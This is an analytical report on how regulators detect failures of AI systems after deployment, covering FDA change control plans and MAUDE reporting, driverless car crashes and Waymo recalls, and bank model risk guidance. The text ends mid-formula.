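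Few companies use these plans so far. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found them for 43 of the 794 AI devices (5.4%) that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Almarie and colleagues reported a much higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). Alshahrani's later copy of the FDA's list has 235 authorisations for that year, which explains part of the difference. The public records are also inconsistent. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* (2026) found 34 radiology AI devices with plans, and for nine of them the FDA's database did not match the device's own summary. Twenty-two of the 34 dated from 2025, so use of the plans seems to be growing in radiology.

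Change control plans solve only part of the problem, because a locked model can become less accurate when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to treat older patients. A plan lets the company respond to this kind of distribution shift, but only after someone notices it. The public summaries for the 34 radiology devices mentioned neither continuous performance monitoring nor any level of distribution shift at which the company would have to retrain the model. Some companies may monitor their products without saying so, but hospitals cannot tell from the summaries which ones do.

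A plan also cannot cover a change that nobody foresaw. The European Union proposes to add similar plans to its medical device rules, and *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026) warns that when developers of innovative AI first apply, they often cannot anticipate the changes they will need.

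## Injury and malfunction reports on AI medical devices

After the FDA clears a device, it relies on post-market surveillance, which collects reports of harm and malfunction once the product is on sale. These reports have long gone into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out that this system developed around hardware such as stents and hip implants. They examined the reports on AI devices and concluded that the system is insufficient for judging whether those devices are safe.

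### Who has to report, and what

US regulations, as published online in the eCFR, give a manufacturer 30 days to file a report once it learns, from any source, that one of its devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same rule requires it to report a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again.

Hospitals have narrower duties. They must report deaths and serious injuries, but reporting malfunctions is optional, according to the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*. Doctors and patients can also file reports voluntarily. A manufacturer does not have to report an event that it decides was purely a user's mistake if nobody died or was seriously injured, according to FDA guidance quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists.

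Each report gives the event type as death, injury or malfunction. The manufacturer also chooses codes from a list of 487 to describe what went wrong with the device.

Injury and malfunction reporting works well when a part breaks. If the motor of an infusion pump seizes, a nurse sees that the drug has stopped flowing, the hospital calls the manufacturer, and an engineer opens the pump and finds a worn bearing. The event has a date, a place and a patient. The engineer can tell from one pump that something is wrong and can easily see that the same fault could kill someone next time.

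### A fall in accuracy that nobody reports

The hypothetical program that marks possible tumours on lung scans found 90% of tumours in the company's tests. A hospital with older patients, whose lungs are more often scarred, buys the program, and there it finds only 75%. In one year, 40 of the hospital's patients have tumours, and the program misses ten of them instead of the expected four.

Somebody has to notice an AI device's error before it can be reported. If a radiologist sees a tumour that the program left unmarked, the patient gets treatment and the radiologist has little reason to report the error. If the radiologist misses the tumour too, somebody would later have to look up what the program had shown to discover the error.

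Even then, one missed tumour is not evidence of a malfunction, because the company had said that the program misses one in ten. About six of the ten misses are due to the change in patients, but nobody can say which six. The problem would be clear only to someone who counted all 40 cases, which the reporting rules don't require anyone to do. A program that really finds 90% of tumours would miss ten or more out of 40 only about once in 200 such years.

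The hospital does not have to report a malfunction. A late cancer diagnosis might count as a serious injury, but only if the staff blame the program and not just the radiologist. The manufacturer has to report what it learns, but it may never see the patients' eventual diagnoses. Anyone filling out the form would also have to name an event and give its date, but the problem was a lower success rate over a year.

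Babic and colleagues make the same point with a program that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the estimate may still be right, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the program gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 are ill, its estimates are badly wrong, and nobody could tell this from a single case. They also describe a program so unhelpful that doctors ignore it, a failure nobody would think to report.

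The report form has no place to record faults that are visible only across many patients. It can record a single wrong answer, and a coding guide from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2026) includes a worked example of an AI failure on a chest X-ray.

### What 943 reports contain

Babic and colleagues linked a set of 823 AI devices, cleared from 2010 to 2023, to 943 reports. They compared these with reports on other devices:

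| | AI devices | Comparison devices |
|---|---|---|
| Reports classed as malfunctions | 91% | 77% |
| Reports concentrated on fewer than five devices | more than 98% | about 85% |
| Location of the event missing | 100% | 90% |
| No information on whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event missing | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation missing | 30% | 13% |

Two of these figures do not match the paper's own counts. The four product codes with the most reports account for 776 of the 943, or 82%. Since one code can cover several devices, four devices should account for at most 82% of the reports, not 98%. The 73% figure also looks too high, because the paper lists 509 blank entries and 101 marked "No information", which together make 65%. That is still well above 43%, but the first discrepancy casts doubt on the claim that reports on AI devices are unusually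 concentrated.

Two products account for 594 of the reports (63%): bioMérieux's mass spectrometer, which identifies microbes in patients' samples, and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor, which people use at home with a phone app. If these two manufacturers had always left out whether the reporter was a health professional, that alone would make this detail missing from 63% of reports. Babic and colleagues do not break the missing entries down by product, so the gap could have more to do with the two companies' habits, or the difficulty of getting details from people at home, than with AI. The location of the event is missing from nine in ten reports on devices in general, so AI can hardly be the main reason for that omission.

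The share of malfunctions is still larger without those two products, at 310 of the remaining 349 reports, or 89%. But the comparison devices include implants, which are more likely to hurt a patient directly when they fail, whereas many AI devices analyse images or samples. A fairer test would compare AI glucose monitors with ordinary glucose monitors.

The paper's better evidence comes from individual reports. Both reports classed as deaths concerned users of the Dario monitor, and neither gave any reason to blame the device. One widow phoned the company to report her husband's death and later made clear that it was unrelated to the monitor. Many of the monitor's reported malfunctions were users' mistakes. One man, for example, had used expired test strips.

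In January 2019 a patient had a negative result from a HeartFlow analysis, which uses a scan to assess blood flow to the heart. The patient later had severe chest pain, a further scan showed that the result had been wrong, and doctors urgently referred the patient for cardiac catheterisation. HeartFlow filed the case as an injury, then traced the error to a human analyst, not the software. Babic and colleagues consider "injury" inaccurate for that reason. This is debatable, because by their own account of the rules a user's error can be a factor in a reportable event, and the patient did receive a wrong result. The category cannot distinguish the software's mistakes from those of people working with it.

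A device with few reports can still have serious problems. The WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets staff monitor patients remotely, had only two reports, but in both the system had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. These failures could have caused serious harm, although they did not.

### Reading the texts instead of the codes

In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) later had GPT-4.1 classify far more of these texts, 1,841 reports on AI devices, without seeing the manufacturers' choices. It disagreed with the manufacturer about the event type in 119 of them, or 6%. Human reviewers judged a sample of these disagreements and, when they had a preference, sided with the model 88% of the time. Manufacturers therefore misclassify some events, but in most reports the event type matches the text, which may itself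 be unreliable.

Deaths were overrepresented among the disagreements. All four reviewers agreed that three reports filed as deaths should have been classified as malfunctions, and that one filed as an injury should have been classified as a death. A stroke patient who could not speak or understand instructions vomited and stopped breathing inside an MRI scanner, where the head coil and the camera's position kept staff from seeing her distress. The scanner is on the FDA's list of AI devices, but nothing in that account involves AI.

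Manufacturers' second most common problem code was "poor quality image", while the model's was "defective component", mainly because a number of reports described faulty probes on one ultrasound machine. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports on AI devices and judged that 108 might be related to the AI, while 148 contained too little information to tell. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026) counted at least 1,401 reports on listed AI devices from 2021 to October 2025, of which at least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming.

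Some reports describe errors one would expect from a trained component. According to one, Sonio Detect, a prenatal ultrasound program, mislabelled fetal structures. The report did not mention harm to any patient, and Samsung Medison, the parent company of the program's maker, replied that it did not indicate a safety issue. According to at least 16 others, Medtronic heart monitors with AI had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed these reports and concluded that the device had missed only one event and that some of the other reports resulted from data display problems. The company did not fully explain each case, so outsiders cannot check its conclusion.

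### A surgical navigation system before and after AI

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the software to identify parts of the patient's anatomy and calculate the shortest valid path between two points. According to Reuters, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury in the roughly three years before that, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events afterwards. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025.

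Most of the injury reports allege that the system gave surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. Cerebrospinal fluid leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued, claiming that the AI contributed. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, says the reports show only that surgeons were using a TruDi system when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the AI to any injury.

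Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, roughly nine times as many. That is a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the AI caused the harm. Reuters does not give the number of operations, and if surgeons used the system nine times as often, the number of reports per operation did not change. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports of one incident, and news of lawsuits can prompt people to report events they otherwise would not have reported.

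Other parts of the software could also have been at fault. An FDA recall record for TruDi describes a mismatch between the true and displayed positions of the tip of a curette, a scraping tool, when surgeons used certain models with one software version. The FDA attributed the mismatch to the software, but an ordinary programming error could produce the same result. An investigator trying to separate these explanations would need the number of operations with each version and logs of what the AI features did in the operations that went wrong, neither of which a MAUDE report contains.

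Even so, the FDA learned of these injuries. A punctured skull is obvious within hours, and the surgeon knows which device was in use, so this is close to the kind of event the reporting system was built to record.

### How much an empty record shows

Most AI devices have no reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found reports for only 36 of 691 devices, and Ren, Zheng and colleagues found them for 52 of 903. As with the low recall rate of standalone software, this could mean that the devices rarely fail, that few people use them, or that they fail in ways the form cannot record. *Unpacking Averages*, an analysis by Health Law Advisor, adds that few AI devices outside radiology have reached the market, so there is little to report on. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* explains that people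 also under-report problems with medical devices of every kind because they do not connect the harm with the device, do not know how to report it, or work where reporting is unusual.

Recalls provide a rough test of how strongly a lack of reports indicates that a device is safe. In the data of Ren, Zheng and colleagues, MAUDE had no reports for 822 of the 860 devices that companies had not recalled (96%) and none for 29 of the 43 recalled devices (67%). For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, the researchers found no safety notice from any of 18 European countries. If one counts the recalled devices as unsafe and the rest as safe, someone who was 80% sure that a device was safe should become only 85% sure after learning that it had no reports, and about 35% sure after learning that it had at least one.

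A report is therefore much stronger evidence than the lack of one, though this calculation probably overstates how informative both are. Widely used devices attract more reports and more recalls, and a report can itself lead to a recall. A device that gradually loses accuracy may prompt neither a report nor a recall, and the calculation then counts it as safe. A hospital that treats an empty MAUDE record as a good sign is relying on a pass that is close to uninformative.

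### Proposed repairs and a new database

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report every three months if they have significantly updated a model's training data or the conditions of its use have changed substantially. This would cover two kinds of distribution shift. In covariate shift, the mix of patients changes, for example from obese younger men to thinner older men. In concept drift, the link between patients' characteristics and their illness changes, so the same measurements no longer predict the same outcome. Manufacturers would also check whether similar patients get similar results, and regulators would ask how well a device performs for different groups.

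These reports would record problems that MAUDE now misses, but only if the manufacturer knows about them. In the lung example, the hospital's patients differ from those in the company's data, and the company may not know. Babic and colleagues accept that such changes can go unnoticed and want to encourage more monitoring. They also want independent investigators to examine serious injuries and deaths before anyone files a report. That would make the categories more reliable, but it could delay warnings that manufacturers must now send within 30 days. Their proposals also include a label, like those on food, that describes the patients on whom the company trained and tested the device. A label cannot show that accuracy has fallen, but it could have prompted the hospital to check.

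Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) argues for limiting special surveillance to AI devices with unpredictable outputs that could cause meaningful harm, and relying on existing processes for the rest, because hospitals will not adopt monitoring that costs too much. This is sensible for software that only sharpens an image. But the existing processes provide little evidence about which devices are riskier, so regulators would have to decide mainly from what a device does rather than from its record.

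The FDA has so far changed how it publishes reports more than what people must report. In March 2026 it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which FDA officials said would replace MAUDE in May and publish reports in real time. The changeover may have taken longer, since *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) still drew on MAUDE in July. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) expects the new system to make it easier to search and compare devices, but notes that reporting duties remain the same. IMDRF's working group on adverse events, which an FDA official co-chairs, listed 43 changes to the codes for device problems in its *Adverse Event Terminology Working Group Update* (2026). Better codes will help a manufacturer describe a wrong result it already knows about.

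The FDA also has fewer specialists to follow up on the reports it receives. Reuters reports that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one of the agency's main device-testing units left or lost their jobs in early 2025. The health department says the agency is still recruiting and applies the same rigorous standards to AI as to other devices.

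## Crash and recall investigations of driverless cars

Driverless cars record what their sensors detect and how the software responds, whereas injury reports on medical devices seldom show what the software did. After a crash, investigators can therefore often reconstruct events to within a fraction of a second. They can also compare the car's behaviour with the checks it had passed.

### Rules for the vehicle and a test for the driver

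Governments have traditionally approved the car and the driver separately. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment and protection in a crash. The brake standard requires a passenger car to stop within 70 metres from 100 km/h. Manufacturers certify their own cars and don't need official approval before selling a model, although NHTSA later buys and tests some cars. In *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), NHTSA reminded a driverless-taxi company that it is illegal to sell a vehicle that fails an applicable standard.

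European countries use type approval instead. The manufacturer submits a sample of a new model, a testing body examines it, and a government authority approves the type before sales begin. The manufacturer must then show that the cars it builds match the sample. This check is independent of the manufacturer, but the traditional requirements cover much the same subjects as the American ones.

Several of these criteria transfer fully to driverless cars. A stopping-distance test measures the tyres and brakes, and the result means the same whether a person or a computer applies them. Crash tests also remain informative, because the strength of a door does not depend on who was steering. Other criteria, such as a clear windscreen, do not apply to a car with nobody at the wheel. Stopping at red lights was the driver's job, so the traditional rules had no criterion for it, and a car with software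 that drove through every red light could meet all the federal standards.

Giving a driverless car a licence test would reveal little about whether it is safe. An examiner can judge a teenager in twenty minutes because the teenager already knows a great deal that the test doesn't cover. The examiner assumes, for example, that the teenager wouldn't drive through a row of cones towards a road crew, and would look for an injured person before moving off after a crash. Software can perform every manoeuvre in the test without these abilities.

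US law can address a driverless car's bad driving through recalls. Manufacturers must recall vehicles that breach a standard or have a defect, including one in software, that creates an unreasonable risk to safety. This old rule works for driverless cars because it does not specify what kind of part has to fail. However, it usually takes effect only after something has gone wrong on the road.

### A fatal test drive in Tempe

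On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with an experimental driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, published the main account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

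The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to Smart Cities Dive, and was traveling at 43 mph at about that time, according to Just Auto. At that speed it would cover about 350 feet in 5.6 seconds, while brakes that only just met the federal standard could stop it in about 120 feet. But the software kept changing its label for her between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that after each change the software no longer used her earlier movements to predict her path. It therefore failed to predict that she would keep walking steadily across the road.

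The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. KPBS (2019) reports that it identified a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to avoid a collision. The system then waited another second before braking, a delay Uber had added because of false alarms. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while the computer was driving, so any test of that feature on a factory model would not apply to this car.

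The safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone, according to the Tempe police, and the NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it listed include Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor supervision of safety drivers and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Uber in Crash Wasn't Designed to See Jaywalkers* adds that Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one less than five months before the crash. The unit running the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan.

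The Volvo was an approved model and its safety driver was a qualified motorist, but nobody outside Uber had to assess whether the software and the driver could operate the car safely together before it went onto public roads. Uber's software could delay braking for a second, so the company relied on the driver to be ready to brake. A driving licence does not show that a person can stay alert for hours with almost nothing to do. The NTSB criticised Arizona for overseeing the tests too little, not for trusting a misleading check. It also asked NHTSA to require safety self-assessments from companies testing such systems, which until then had been voluntary.

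### The second movement of a Cruise taxi

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the taxi began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet and causing severe injuries.

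Pulling over after a minor side collision is sensible because it clears the lane, but people do it only once they know that nobody is lying in the way. A law firm's review for Cruise, described in IoT World Today, found that the company's car had failed to detect a woman underneath it. According to the review, an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

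Cruise had passed more checks than Uber. Its state permits to run cars with nobody inside rested largely on the company's own tests and its certification that the cars were safe. Less than two months before the crash, California's Public Utilities Commission voted to let Cruise charge for driverless rides at any hour across San Francisco. John Reynolds, a commissioner who voted in favour, said at the time that the commission did not yet have the data to judge the cars by the standard for human drivers. Officials therefore acted on the earlier approvals, though at least one of them knew how little evidence there was. The approvals lacked a criterion for how the car behaved after a collision, including whether it could detect a person underneath.

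The company also failed to report the crash properly. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, a rule written for the new technology. In early messages to some regulators, Cruise wrote that the car had stopped after hitting the woman and left out the dragging. At meetings the next day, staff played or tried to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging but did not mention it aloud, according to Cruise's summary of the review. The lawyers interviewed 88 people and concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive in those briefings. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, notes that Cruise did mention the dragging in its 30-day report to NHTSA.

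California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash, and the company recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software. Krisher (2023) reports that the updated cars would stay still in similar cases. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. Police can question the driver after an ordinary crash, but here the company held the full record, and regulators depended on it to point out the worst part.

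### Waymo's recalls and the freeway ban

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, operates driverless taxis in 15 US cities. It issued six recalls for driving faults in the period from May 2025 to November 2026:

| Recall | Fault | Vehicles | Known events | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Hit gates, chains and similar barriers | 1,212 | 16 collisions, no injuries | New software on all cars by December 2024 |
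| December 2025 | Drove past stopped school buses | 3,067 | 12 citations, no collisions | New software on all cars by 17 November 2025 |
| May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for floodwater on faster roads | 3,791 | 1 described in the report | Limits on where and when cars drive, final remedy in development |
| June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 13 entries | New software on all cars by 29 June 2026 |
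| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 incidents, no collisions | No freeway driving, final remedy in development |
| November 2026 | Responded wrongly to people directing traffic | 4,488 | 1 collision described | New software by 6 November 2026 |

Waymo has recalled its cars for dangerous driving without naming any federal standard that they failed. NHTSA's recall form has two fields for the federal standards that a vehicle breaches. Both are blank in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Reports* on school buses (25E084, 2025), floodwater (26E026, 2026) and construction zones (26E035, 2026), and both are marked "not reported" in its report on gates and chains (25E-034, 2025).

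A software update caused the school-bus fault. Waymo's cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on while the bus still had its stop arm out. Licensing rests on the assumption that a driver who could stop for a bus in July can still do so in September, but a software release can make that false for thousands of cars at once.

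Waymo validated a software correction and installed it on every affected car by 17 November. NHTSA said all the vehicles were repaired, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). The usual measure of a recall's progress is the share of cars that have received the remedy. This works for a leaking brake hose because engineers can show on a test bench that the new hose holds, so installing it makes each car safe in that respect. Waymo reached 100% in under two weeks, but the figure would have been the same if the new software had not worked.

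Schools in Austin, Texas, soon reported at least three more violations, according to The Washington Times (2025). Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the remedy was adequate, because most known incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it.

That fact is weaker evidence than it sounds. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before it was corrected, and the inquiry began almost a year after that. If incidents had continued at the same monthly rate, about 85% of them would have come after the correction, so a bare majority could still mean a considerable improvement. School holidays and the growth of the fleet complicate the comparison. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une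 nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). The correction probably reduced the problem but did not end it at once, although the word "repaired" implied that it had.

The freeway recalls are clearer evidence that people relied on a passing test result. In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, and on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving, changed the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo's expansion process already included closed-course trials and phased tests on public roads.

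*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo released another update to reduce these incidents, but within days three cars entered lanes closed off with cones, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Also on 6 November, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco.

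California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, according to Long Beach Post's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in other states too, but still operates on ordinary streets. The DMV noted that the latest incidents followed the restrictions and corrective actions after 18 May, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*.

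Both Waymo and the DMV had let the cars return to freeways after the June update. Waymo's recall report does not describe how the company tested that update or how many kinds of lane closure the tests covered. Road crews close lanes with different arrangements of cones, signs and trucks, so a car that handles the May closures may still fail at closures arranged differently. The missing criterion seems to have been a test on a wide enough variety of closures that were not used to develop the update.

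### Counting human takeovers

Regulators and the press have looked for a simple measure of how well a car drives itself. California has long required companies that test with safety drivers to report disengagements, which occur when automated driving ends and the human takes over. These reports resemble reliability records for machinery, in which a pump that stops once in 10,000 hours is better than one that stops once in 1,000. That comparison is informative if someone counts every failure and the pumps do similar work.

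Test cars meet neither condition. Suppose one company tests in a crowded city centre and tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt, which they do 100 times in 100,000 miles. A second company tests on quiet suburban roads, tells its drivers to take over only to prevent a crash, and records 10 takeovers over the same distance. The second company's takeover rate is a tenth of the first's, but its software may be worse.

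An inattentive safety driver also makes the takeover rate look better. In the Tempe crash, the driver took hold of the steering wheel less than a second before impact, so the approach to the crash would have counted as miles without a takeover. The rate can still be useful for comparisons within one company. If the same drivers follow the same instructions on the same routes and take over half as often after an update, the software has probably improved.

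### How many miles are enough

A count of miles driven without a death measures harm directly, but it is hard to interpret because deaths are rare even with human drivers. The United States has recently had about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles.

Suppose a fleet has fatal crashes at a constant average rate of *r* per mile, independently of one another. The probability that it drives *n* miles without one is e^(−rn). To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *r*, this probability must be 5% or less, which gives

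n = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r.

With *r* at 1.2 per 100 million, and one death per fatal crash, the answer is about 250 million miles. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation made this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016) and got 275 million, because the death rate they used was lower. Any fatal crash during the test raises the requirement:

| Fatal crashes during the test | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.2 per 100 million |
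|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million |
| 1 | 395 million |
| 2 | 525 million |

Showing a modest improvement takes many more miles. If a fleet's true rate is 20% below the human rate, it must drive about 4.5 billion miles to have a roughly even chance of demonstrating any improvement with the same confidence.

In October 2025 Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA, so 250 million miles would have taken almost two and a half years. But the software changes during that time. If a release is used for six weeks at that pace, the cars drive 12 million miles with it. Even with no deaths, this shows only that the death rate is below 25 per 100 million miles, about twenty times the human rate. Citing a longer record means assuming that the old miles are still evidence about the new software. This is often reasonable, since releases have much in common, but the school-bus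 fault appeared in a single release after the fleet had driven more than 100 million miles. Distribution shift is also a problem, because miles in dry Phoenix are weak evidence about driving in snow.

### Fewer crashes than human drivers

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so injury rates can be usefully compared sooner. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, describes an analysis, published by Waymo in September 2026, of 271 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, or 841 fewer, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026).

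Those two figures imply that human drivers would have had about 1,025 injury crashes over the same distance and that Waymo's cars had about 185. With this many crashes, the plausible range for the reduction, allowing for chance, is only about 79% to 85%. The estimate for human drivers is a greater source of uncertainty because it depends on choosing similar roads and allowing for unreported crashes. But it would have to be more than five times too high to erase the difference.

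The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, also counted far fewer crashes for Waymo than for human drivers. Over about 50 million miles, the rates were 1.28 and 4.06 crashes per million miles, a reduction of 68%, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. This difficulty makes the exact percentage uncertain but gives little reason to doubt that Waymo's cars crash less.

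This is better evidence of safe driving than any vehicle standard provides, because it counts injuries and does not depend on assumptions about who is driving. It is compatible with the recalls, because a fleet can be much safer than human drivers on average and still be unusually dangerous to one group of people. The 11 closed-lane incidents caused no collisions, so they are not in the crash count, but each one put a car where road crews might have been working. California banned the cars from freeways but left them on city streets, which is consistent with both the injury data and the recalls.

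An average also cannot show whether a careful driver would have avoided a particular crash. NHTSA is investigating a January 2026 collision near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to the agency, a child ran out from behind a double-parked car and a Waymo car hit the child, who had minor injuries. A company must also drive a very long way on public roads before it has a crash record. A new company has none when it applies for its first permit, and Waymo's record is not evidence about anyone else's software.

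### Rules that ask how the car drives

Newer laws are meant to add the missing criterion before a car goes into service. The European Union has had type-approval rules for fully automated driving systems since 2022, at first for limited numbers of vehicles. In January 2026, a United Nations working party approved a draft regulation that would apply more widely, and scheduled a final vote for June. Because UN vehicle regulations normally take effect at least six months after adoption, manufacturers could not expect to use it before 2027.

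The draft requires a system to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. The manufacturer has to present a safety case, as under UL 4600, and let inspectors audit how it manages safety. Inspectors also test the vehicle on tracks and public roads, and the manufacturer must keep monitoring and reporting its performance in service. This monitoring and reporting would help with faults introduced by an update. A parallel UN text suits countries that rely on self-certification, such as the United States.

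Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, passed in May 2024, sets a similar standard: self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It makes a company legally responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives and creates independent inspectors to investigate incidents. It also makes it a crime for a company to withhold or falsify important safety information, the kind of failure that followed the Cruise crash. The government plans to allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027. Before the full system takes effect, the government has to define "careful and competent" in more detail and decide what evidence would prove that a vehicle meets the standard.

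US federal rulemaking has concentrated instead on removing criteria that plainly do not apply to cars without manual controls. In September 2025, NHTSA announced plans to revise its standards for gear controls, windscreen wiping and defrosting, and lights so that companies could build such cars more easily. None of these changes would add a test of how the cars drive. In January 2025, the agency had proposed a voluntary national programme to review automated driving systems more closely. In Waymo's 2026 recalls, NHTSA was still treating dangerous driving as a defect to correct after the cars were on the road.

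## Supervisory rules and compliance audits in banking and hiring

Unlike a car crash, a wrongly refused loan or wrongly rejected job application usually goes unnoticed. The applicant applies elsewhere, and nobody finds out whether they would have repaid the loan or done the job well. Supervisors of banks and employers therefore rely heavily on documents, such as a validation report on a lending model, a letter giving the reasons for a refusal, or a published audit of a hiring tool.

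### The 2011 guidance on bank models

Banks use quantitative models to decide who gets a loan, how much money to hold against losses and which payments look like fraud. Model risk management is the set of rules they follow to check and monitor these models. In the United States, the main text for fifteen years was SR 11-7, a supervisory letter issued in April 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, traces the letter to the 2008 financial crisis and to banks' earlier reliance on models that underestimated how many things could go wrong at once.

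The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". The inputs may be words or expert opinions, provided that the output is a quantity. Validation, the work of checking that a model performs as expected, has three core elements:

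- Evaluation of conceptual soundness covers the quality of the design and the evidence for the methods and variables chosen.
- Ongoing monitoring covers whether the bank is using the model as intended, and whether changes in products, customers or markets call for a new one.
- Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what later happened.

The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", in which informed people with no stake in the model look for its limitations and can get it changed. Effective challenge depends on their incentives, competence and influence.

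To see how well these items suit AI, suppose a bank has two systems. One is a scorecard, a formula that gives loan applicants points for things like past payments and predicts how likely they are to default. The other is a language-model assistant, rented from a vendor, that staff use to summarise loan files and draft letters to customers.

### A scorecard and an assistant, item by item

The scorecard is plainly a model under the 2011 definition, but the assistant is harder to classify. Although a language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, the staff receive text, so a bank could reasonably decide that a letter-drafting tool is not a model. If a loan officer asks the same tool to rate an applicant's risk from 1 to 10, the output is a quantity and the definition fits much better. Whether the guidance applies would therefore depend on what an employee typed. The Federal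 Reserve did allow for borderline cases. In a note to the 2011 letter, it asks banks to keep a rigorous control process for qualitative approaches that fall outside the definition.

Conceptual soundness is a useful test of the scorecard. A reviewer can ask why each variable should predict default and look for supporting research and data. Nobody chose such variables for the assistant. The reviewer can still confirm that its network follows a published design and that the vendor's documentation describes the training in general terms. But almost any commercial language model would pass that check, including one that invents loan terms, so the bank would learn little from a pass. The reviewer would learn more from the bank's own choices, such as which files the assistant can open and whether a person reads each letter before it goes out.

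For ongoing monitoring, banks commonly compare the applicants of today with those on whom they developed the scorecard. One measure is the population stability index,

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ),

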